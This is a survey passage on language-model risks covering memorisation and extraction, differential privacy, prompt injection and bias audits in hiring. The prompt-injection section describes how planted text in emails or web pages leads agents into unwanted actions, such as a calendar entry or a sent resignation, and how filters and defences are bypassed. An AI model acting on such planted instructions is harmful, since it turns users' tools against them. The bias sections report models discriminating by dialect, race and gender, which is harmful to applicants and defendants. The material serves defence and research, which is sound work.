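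Carlini and colleagues measured all three effects on the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and whose training data is public. A tenfold increase in size raised the extractable share of their test passages by 19 percentage points. For the 6-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450. To check that the larger models were not simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

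They had deliberately picked many heavily repeated passages, so these figures are not shares of the whole dataset. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the whole dataset. The results are now dated, since these were small base models without the post-training of a chatbot. The researchers expected memorisation to get worse as models grew, unless developers took measures against it. But developers have also used more text, and the 2024 paper *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* found in tests on very small models that more training data leads to less memorisation. The two trends have opposite effects, and only tests on current models can show which is stronger.

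Because repetition increases memorisation, removing repeated text before training, known as deduplication, helps reduce it. Carlini and colleagues still found some memorisation of passages that occurred only a few times. A program that looks for identical text may also miss an address that appears in a different sentence on each of ten pages. Developers also reintroduce some repetition when they include a good document in training several times, as VaultGemma's developers did.

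An attacker can try more than once to extract a memorised passage. If each attempt produces the passage with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a passage of 50 tokens, p is the product of 50 probabilities, so even if the model gives each correct token a probability of 87%, p is only about 0.001. With n = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and about 3,000 attempts raise it to 95%. A test that prompts the model once can therefore miss a passage that an attacker would get through repeated attempts.

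The formula also shows when a risk is negligible. Cooper and colleagues found that for some book passages a probability as low as 10⁻²¹ was still evidence of memorisation, because comparable unseen text was even less probable. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing such a passage, which at 1,000 a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. They propose to call text extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and appears within a realistic number of attempts. An attacker must also have a suitable prompt and be able to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The value of p for real personal data has to be measured.

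### Differential privacy and its cost

Deduplication makes memorisation less likely but guarantees nothing. Differential privacy does give a guarantee, in the form of a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

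The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn about the record from the trained model. (This δ is unrelated to the one in the feedback loop.) VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, if a model trained without the record would produce a certain seven-digit phone number once in ten million attempts, a model trained with it would produce that number at most about seven times in ten million.

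To achieve this, Google's engineers changed how training updates the model's weights. For each training sequence, the software computes a change to the weights and shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes for a large batch, about 518,000 sequences in VaultGemma's case, and adds random noise. The noise hides the contribution of a single sequence, but the model can still learn patterns that many sequences share.

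This also determines what the guarantee does not cover. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that it has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. The limit weakens quickly with repetition, because ε grows in proportion to the number of sequences that contain the fact. For a phone number in seven sequences, e² becomes e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, and the ceiling rises from seven in ten million to roughly 12%. That is a worst case, but it means that the guarantee is of little use to someone whose address is all over the web. Differential privacy does not remove bias either, because a private model is supposed to learn patterns that occur in thousands of sequences, such as "she" following "nurse".

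Within its limits the method seems to work. Google tested about a million training passages, giving the model 50 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 50, and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some. The price is a much less capable model, as these test scores in per cent show:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 (2019), not private |
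|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Picking a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Google judged VaultGemma comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. The gap is largest in general knowledge, as expected if the noise masks facts that appear in few sequences.

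A private model can invent facts in place of those it failed to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned an older open model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles that were too recent for its original training data, then had it write articles on the same topics. Software split the results into single claims and checked each against the real article. For topics in AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The drop at ε = 16 was too small to rule out chance, but science topics showed a similar decline, and human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. VaultGemma was also less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise flattens the model's probabilities,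 which makes wrong tokens more likely. In a hospital, such a model could protect patients' records but create a new danger by inventing more facts.

Google has since worked on a cheaper use of the method, which is to fine-tune an existing model privately. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presented tools for this, so that a company could adapt a model to its own confidential documents. Private fine-tuning protects those documents but not the pretraining text, which the model may already have memorised. VaultGemma's developers had warned that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

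## Why models follow instructions hidden in text, and what defences can promise

Prompt injection arises from the way a model reads its context, whereas bias and memorisation come from training. The context is a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in the model enforces which parts can serve as instructions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p ‖ d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that describes the task, d is the outside data and ‖ joins the two strings. Someone who controls only d can still put instructions in it, because p and d are both ordinary language.

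### From an email to an unwanted action

Suppose a garden club's newsletter ends with a line asking the reader's AI assistant to add the plant sale to the calendar. Nothing happens when the newsletter arrives, because the mail program treats it only as text. Later, the user asks the assistant to summarise the new emails. The assistant opens the inbox, and the newsletter's text is added to its context after the developer's rules and the user's request.

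The model now computes probabilities for the next token. The most likely token begins a summary, but post-training has also rewarded the model for carrying out requests, so the first token of a calendar command gets some probability, say 2%. If the software happens to pick that token, the rest of the command becomes likely too. The software checks that the command has the right format and that the user has connected a calendar, and then creates the entry. It cannot check who wanted the entry, because the command doesn't record which sentence led to it.

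The model can't just skip the newsletter, since it has to read the text to summarise it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, show where the two kinds of text mix. At a position where the model is about to choose an action, the attention mechanism computes

Σ αⱼvⱼ (over trusted tokens) + Σ αⱼvⱼ (over untrusted tokens)

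where vⱼ is the information from token j and αⱼ the weight it receives. Training can make the weights on the newsletter's last line small. A standard transformer has no switch that sets them to zero for decisions about tools and leaves them alone for the summary.

### How the idea developed

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, when asked to translate a text, followed an instruction inside the text instead. Warning the model about such instructions in the prompt did not help. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" and pointed out that developers were already building products by joining their own prompt to whatever a user typed. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat older kinds of attack on websites but had no reliable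 answer to this one.

In these first cases, the person typing was also the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker is an outsider with no access to the system. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves with GPT-4. They also foresaw that an email assistant could pass planted text on to other people's assistants, like a computer worm. They showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would succeed.

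In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safety rules. Willison (2025) complained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaks often dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model company and don't see it as their own security problem.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name from SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form, such as a surname. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can make the database run it.

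Parameterised queries prevent this attack. The website sends the database a command with a placeholder and passes the surname separately, so the database treats the surname only as a value. Willison hoped language models could work the same way, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader soon pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted the two separately and was still vulnerable. By April 2023 Willison thought the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

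In December 2025 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post arguing that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. A database processes commands and values separately, so engineers can enforce the boundary between them. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that for a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Engineers who treat prompt injection like SQL injection will therefore expect a fix that removes the flaw, and may connect a model to sensitive tools in the belief that they have applied it.

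He preferred to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually correct such a program, but he doubted that anyone could fully correct a language model. He recalled that SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites came to depend on databases. He feared the pattern would repeat as companies added AI to most of their software.

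Some sources still compare prompt injection to SQL injection. Teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin present it as an old class of bug in a new setting. Pant and colleagues prefer a comparison with buffer overflows, in which a computer runs data as code because both share one memory. Engineers needed about three decades of successive measures to contain buffer overflows. Both comparisons explain the cause of prompt injection, but the SQL one is misleading about the cure, at least as long as the cure has to work inside the model.

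### Training the model to rank its sources

One family of defences keeps the single sequence but trains the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above any in retrieved text. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones. If a developer sets up a bot to sell cars, it should answer in Spanish when a customer asks it to, but not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

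To teach the first behaviour, they split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. To teach the second, they trained it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the conflicting instruction. They treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore, and generated examples with a second model that was rewarded for confusing the first. The trained model resisted many more attacks, including jailbreaks, which were not in the training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

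That model is now old, but companies still use the approach. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five ranks and takes the severity of a violation into account. OpenAI has also automated the search for attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that proposes an injection, receives a simulated browser agent's response and then tries again. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks it had found.

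All such training changes how likely a model is to follow a hidden instruction, but does not guarantee that it never will. Suppose training cuts the chance of the unwanted calendar entry from 2% to 0.01%. A newsletter sent to one assistant will then almost never produce the entry, but one sent to 100,000 will still produce about ten. Attackers also choose their wording, so a low average success rate across known wordings is weak evidence of how often the most effective one would work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites tests in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them. More training examples do not necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection may contain the same attack many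 times.

Ranking also relies on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that if the surrounding software gives a stranger's text a trusted label, the training makes the model more likely to obey it. A fixed ranking is also sometimes wrong. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever the boss's latest email requests, the instructions in that email should count.

Companies often add a filter that looks for injections before the text reaches the model. Willison calls 95% detection a failing grade in web security. If a filter misses one attempt in 20, an attacker who makes 60 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the best attacks now resemble the stories fraudsters tell people. Detecting one is therefore as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the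 context needed to judge it.

### Limiting what the text can trigger

The other family of defences assumes that some planted text will fool the model, and restricts what can happen next. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, stated the principle strictly: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. They described six designs that approach this in different ways. Four of them differ as follows for an email assistant:

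| Design | What planted text can still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own request | The assistant can do only what its developers foresaw, and cannot summarise |
| Plan then execute: the model fixes its list of actions before reading any email | Change the content of a planned message, and sometimes its recipient | The model cannot add a step because of something it reads |
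| Dual LLM: one model plans and uses tools, another reads emails and has no tools | Distort the text that the second model returns | The task must divide cleanly between the two models |
| Code then execute: the model writes a whole program, which then runs on the emails | Distort values that the program uses | The program must provide for every case in advance |

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds checks to the last design. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Whenever the program needs something from an email, a quarantined model without tools extracts it, and the interpreter stores it with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. Before each use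 of a tool, a policy checks the action and these labels, then allows or denies the action.

For the garden club's newsletter, the program would fetch the new emails, have the quarantined model summarise each one and display the results. The program contains no calendar command, and the newsletter cannot add one because the planning model never reads it. The quarantined model may still follow the planted line, but the worst it can produce is a bad summary. CaMeL thus achieves something like the parameterised query that Willison wanted by keeping the commands in a program outside the model and treating the newsletter only as a value.

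The labels matter when a correct plan depends on an untrusted value. Suppose the user writes, "Find our accountant's new address in my inbox and send her the tax file." The plan is right, but a swindler may have sent a false address. A policy can forbid sending tax files to any address that came from an email, but it will then also block the accountant's real new address. Someone has to choose between these outcomes. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantees of CaMeL and similar systems all refer to a policy set in advance, and asks where that policy is supposed to come from.

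An assistant may also act on false information that contains no instruction, such as an email wrongly saying that a meeting has been cancelled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore predicts that separating instructions from data would not be enough, even if someone achieved it perfectly. Text that an agent saves to memory on Monday can also affect what it does on Tuesday. *SPA* (2026) keeps the labels attached to saved material between requests, and its tests show a trade-off between security and usefulness.

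Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simpler rule for preventing data theft. An agent is dangerous when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. If any one of these is missing, planted text cannot make the agent send private data to an attacker. The rule protects only against theft. An assistant that cannot contact anyone could still put the plant sale in the calendar or delete an email.

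OpenAI applied much the same idea in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that became widely available in June 2026. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI) explains that the setting limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. It also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. An instruction planted in a stored page can still make an answer wrong.

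Firm rules prevent data leaks only through the routes their designers thought of. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only certain addresses, but in July 2026 Willison (2026) described how a researcher had extracted personal details through an exception to this rule, which Anthropic then closed. Asking the user to approve each action covers more cases in principle, but people tire of it. Willison also reported an Anthropic test in which 1,053 paid testers were shown one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests, and only 13.6% refused it.

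### Can anyone solve it?

David C expects that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind that SQL injection has. Pant and colleagues tried to prove a version of this. They showed that the lowest possible error in telling, from a model's internal representation, whether a piece of text is trusted is

½(1 − TV)

if both kinds are equally common. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same representations and 1 when these never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best detector is wrong 1% of the time. They concluded that nothing that works only inside such a model can guarantee that a mere change in how an outsider encodes a message will not change the model's decisions about tools.

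The proof is weaker than it sounds. The overlap is certain at the model's input, because the word "the" has the same representation wherever it occurs. Pant and colleagues assume that there is also an overlap in the later layers, where the model has taken context into account. The proof also shows only that errors are possible, so they could still be very rare.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a similar limit for software that rewrites prompts before the model sees them. If the software leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it must also leave unchanged at least one prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Under further assumptions, some prompts just beyond that border remain unsafe after rewriting. The theorem does not cover filters that block prompts outright, because they can treat similar prompts very differently.

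Neither proof rules out CaMeL. Pant and colleagues explicitly exempt systems in which something outside the model authorises tool use. Good architecture could therefore contain the problem even if no one can fully solve it inside the model.

OpenAI takes the second view. It expects that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares an agent with a customer-service worker who will sometimes believe a false story. The employer caps the refunds the worker can grant, so one lie costs the company little. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected that companies can train people to recognise scams, whereas OpenAI is responsible for fixing this flaw, and that the comparison makes failure seem acceptable. The objection is fair about responsibility, but a cap on refunds limits the loss whoever is to blame.

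Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. Anthropic is more confident about its coding agent, after an outside firm made 720 attempts to hijack it in July 2026 and none succeeded. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test. In August, Willison passed on a security researcher's claim to have found an attack that usually worked.

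A fixed plan suits an assistant that summarises email, because the contents of the emails should rarely change the steps. It suits an agent less well when the next step depends on what the agent has just read. The television refund that OpenAI proposes for Dots involves all three parts of the trifecta, because it needs the user's purchase records, the shop's web pages and a message to the shop. A developer who built an agent for that task alone could allow it to message only the shop and send only the order number, but Dots has to accept tasks that nobody has written a policy for.

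## Controlled tests of bias in models

In theory, a model will pick up group differences from its training text, but researchers can't tell from theory alone which differences remain after post-training or how large they are in a finished product. They measure this with audits, in which they give a model two inputs that differ only in a name, a dialect or a stated group and compare its answers over many trials.

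Economists devised the method to study human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

### How an audit works

Suppose a researcher makes two copies of each of 1,000 résumés, puts "Emily" at the top of one and "Lakisha" at the top of the other, and asks a model whether to invite the applicant to an interview. The model invites both applicants in 300 pairs, neither in 640, only Emily in 40 and only Lakisha in 20. The invitation rate is 34% for Emily and 32% for Lakisha, a gap of two percentage points.

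The 940 pairs with matching answers add nothing to the gap. If the name made no difference, the other 60 should divide about evenly, like 60 tosses of a coin. A standard check, McNemar's test, computes

(|40 − 20| − 1)² / (40 + 20) ≈ 6.0

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the name probably mattered. With 100 pairs and a split of four to two, the gap would still be two points, but the test would give 0.17, a value chance could easily produce. Audits therefore need thousands of pairs to detect gaps of this size.

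Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name also signals education, income and citizenship, so careful audits use many names for each group. Comparing two groups can also hide an effect on both. When *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added résumés with no name, one model rated a well-qualified applicant higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with none.

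### Occupations and dialect: the tests of 2023 and 2024

In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four models ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. They wrote new sentences because the models had probably seen the usual test, WinoBias, in training. Each of their 15 sentence patterns paired a stereotypically male occupation with a stereotypically female one. Swapping the pronoun and the order of the occupations produced 60 sentences, and each model answered each sentence three times.

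When a pronoun could refer to either of two people, the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose a stereotypically female occupation if the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose a stereotypically male one if it was "he". Their answers mentioned the ambiguity only 5% of the time. Stereotypes rarely overrode what a sentence stated. When names made clear who held each job, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse", the models answered correctly in 97% to 99% of cases.

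Kotek and colleagues also claimed that the models amplified bias beyond American labour statistics. For "she", the models chose female-typed occupations more often, and male-typed ones less often, than women's share of those jobs would suggest. The researchers found no similar effect for "he". This claim is weaker than the finding that the models' choices were skewed. If women hold 88% of nursing posts and 40% of doctors' posts, and the nurse and the doctor are equally likely to be late, "she" means the nurse with a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.40), or 69%. Under greedy decoding, a model with exactly that estimate would still choose the nurse every time.

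Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested models for racial bias without mentioning race to them. They used tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States, and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. For example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They put each text t into a prompt v(t), such as "a person who says *t* tends to be", and compared the two dialects by the probability P(x | v(t)) of a next word x, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

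"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. All five linked African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Appalachian English and text with errors did not produce the same stereotypes, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not explain the result.

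When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the adjectives the models most strongly associated with the group were all positive, but they were all negative when dialect was the only cue. Training on human feedback had improved the open answers of GPT-3.5 compared with GPT-3, but made no significant difference to the hidden associations that dialect revealed. Larger models had weaker open stereotypes and stronger hidden ones.

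The hidden associations were also more negative than any that American surveys recorded between 1933 and 2012. But those surveys asked people explicitly about African Americans, while the models saw only dialect, so the comparison doesn't show that models judge the writers of these tweets more harshly than human readers would. The percentages measure an association rather than a risk to defendants, since no court sentences a person based on a tweet.

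### Associations that survive post-training

GPT-4 did well on the usual bias tests. On one, it correctly answered that there was not enough information in 98% of the questions where that was so. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, looked for bias that such tests miss. They published the final version in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. Their method adapts a psychological test in which people sort words into two categories. The model receives a shuffled list and must write one of two group names, a or b, next to each word. If A is the set of words stereotypically linked to a, B the set linked to b, and N counts the words from a set that the model gave to a group, the score is

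bias = N(a, A)/[N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B)/[N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and a score of 1 means the model assigned every word to the group stereotypically linked with it. In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It gave "girl" five arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two arts subjects, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", for a score of 1.

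Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. The sorting task exaggerates the strength of the bias because the model must assign every word to one group, so a faint but steady preference gets the same score as a strong one. The word "black" also names a colour and has gloomy uses unrelated to people. The bias was smaller when African or Arab names replaced "black", and it disappeared with Asian and Hispanic names.

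A second test was more like a real decision. The model wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then matched the two candidates to jobs as a secretary and an executive. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretary's job. The effects in this test were weaker than in the sorting task, but again appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

Other researchers have found the same split between open and hidden bias. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), larger models and more training data reduced open bias while hidden bias grew. Post-training suppressed open bias but had limited effect on hidden bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering lowers some hidden biases in newer models, but not all.

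Stereotypes also affect the text a model writes. For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. American census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, so the model created an age gap that is absent from those data. The census comparison covers only age, so it doesn't show whether the difference in experience is realistic.

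Guilbeault and colleagues then had the model score the résumés. Older applicants scored higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's, so older men scored highest. But among young applicants, women scored higher than men. Someone who tested only applicants in their twenties would have concluded that the model favours women.

### Résumé screening, where the bias often runs the other way

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 by having it score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with names assigned at random. Women scored 0.45 points higher than comparable men. Compared with White men, White women scored 0.22 points higher, Black women 0.38 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. An average over all Black applicants would have mostly hidden this pattern, because Black women's higher scores offset Black men's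 lower ones.

Researchers repeated the test on four more models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All five models favoured women, and most scored Black men lower than White men (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). In *JobFair* (2024), Wang and Wu found seven of ten models biased against men in at least one industry. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that the models slightly favoured women and applicants who were not White.

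The broadest recent audit comes from Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, who tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They matched invented applicants to 6,006 real job advertisements, with four pairs for each, and asked for a one-word decision on whether to call the applicant. These are the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
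|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured White and male applicants. Every later model either had no clear gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, and women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant race or gender gap, but other models of that generation did, including GLM-5.1, which favoured Black applicants by 1.6 points.

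Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had five older models estimate a salary for each, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions with every model in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, the difference was $899 in the recruiter's role. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, no model from 2024 or later significantly favoured men for a callback.

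Some of the pay gap came from wording, since the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic" and the male ones used adjectives such as "decisive". In a smaller test with identical adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate for the recruiter in three of four models, but for the senior expert in only one of four. Where this effect was detectable, it made up roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

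*Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.0 with 30 paired prompts for letters recommending trainee surgeons. It found no significant gender difference in length or broad measures of language, and only small differences in certain types of words. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Why the direction differs

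Hidden cues are only part of the explanation. Developers train models not to repeat open stereotypes, and the people who rate answers are less likely to notice a stereotype about a dialect. But Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a hidden cue can also favour Black applicants. They removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly White university such as Georgetown. The open models they tested favoured the applicants from the Black colleges, whereas dialect had hurt Black applicants in the tests by Hofmann and colleagues. Prestige and other associations of a college might also play a part, although removing the models' internal signal for race greatly reduced the gap.

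Many researchers suspect that post-training over-corrects for bias. Gaebler and colleagues proposed this explanation for their results, and Gao and colleagues think that successive rounds of training first reversed the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality. Post-training can magnify raters' preferences enough to make over-correction possible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Gao and colleagues compared different finished models rather than one model before and after post-training, and GPT-3.5-turbo was their only example of the older generation.

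Audits disagree most about GPT-3.5. It favoured men in the audit by Gao and colleagues, who asked for a yes or no, but women in the one by An and colleagues, who asked for a score. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) cites two further résumé studies of a single version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias and the other none. If the task can reverse the result for one model, a comparison between generations is convincing only when the task stays the same, as it did for Gao and colleagues, and it holds only for that task.

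Adding realistic detail to a test can also change its result. Karvonen and Marks first repeated simple tests in which an instruction not to discriminate had removed nearly all bias. They then kept the instruction and added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Mistral Small's gap, for instance, rose from 2 points to 11. The researchers deleted the mention of diversity from the description of Meta's culture in case it was responsible, but this made little difference. The tests were more realistic than earlier ones but still not close to real recruitment, partly because they lacked detailed job descriptions.

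They had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. They averaged the model's internal numbers for prompts about each group, and took the difference between the averages as a direction u. For each internal state v, they then computed

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the groups. Every applicant thus gets the same neutral value for race or gender. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, at little cost to general knowledge in most of the models. An employer can use the method only on a model whose internals are accessible, which excludes most commercial chatbots.

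Some language models in hiring studies are embedding models rather than chatbots. They turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and rank résumés by similarity, without producing an answer for a person to judge. In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington found that three such models favoured White-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%. These percentages are how often one group came out ahead, so they can't be compared with a two-point gap in callbacks.

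### Reflection, amplification or reversal?

Tests have found all three, against different benchmarks:

| Test | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and occupations (Kotek and colleagues) | US labour statistics | Amplification for "she", not for "he" |
| Ages in generated résumés (Guilbeault and colleagues) | US census | Amplification: a gap where the census has none |
| Dialect (Hofmann and colleagues) | Surveys of American attitudes | More negative than the surveys, but more positive when asked openly |
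| Callbacks, GPT-3.5-turbo (Gao and colleagues) | Gap among human employers | Reflection, or slight amplification |
| Callbacks, models since 2024 (Gao and colleagues) | Gap among human employers | No clear gap, or reversal |

The human benchmark for callbacks comes from a 2022 experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies. Gao and colleagues use a racial gap of 1.6 percentage points from that experiment, adjusted for employer and occupation, and conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was larger. Keita and colleagues cite a gap of 2.1 points from the same experiment, which almost equals the model's 2.12.

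These tests don't compare models' output with their training data, so they leave open whether chatbots amplify bias in the strict sense used by Zhao and colleagues. By the standard of equal treatment, a reversed preference is as much a bias as the original one. In simple hiring decisions, the old pattern of favouring White men is now hard to find, but the evidence on pay, dialect and word associations still points towards familiar stereotypes, mostly in models from 2024 or earlier.

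### Languages, cultures and politics

Companies measure gaps in a model's performance between languages by translating a test and comparing scores. In Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Opus 4.1, the model's general-knowledge score in Spanish was about 98% of its score in English, and its score in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, was about 80%. A translated test measures how much a model knows in a language, but its questions may still be about American law or history.

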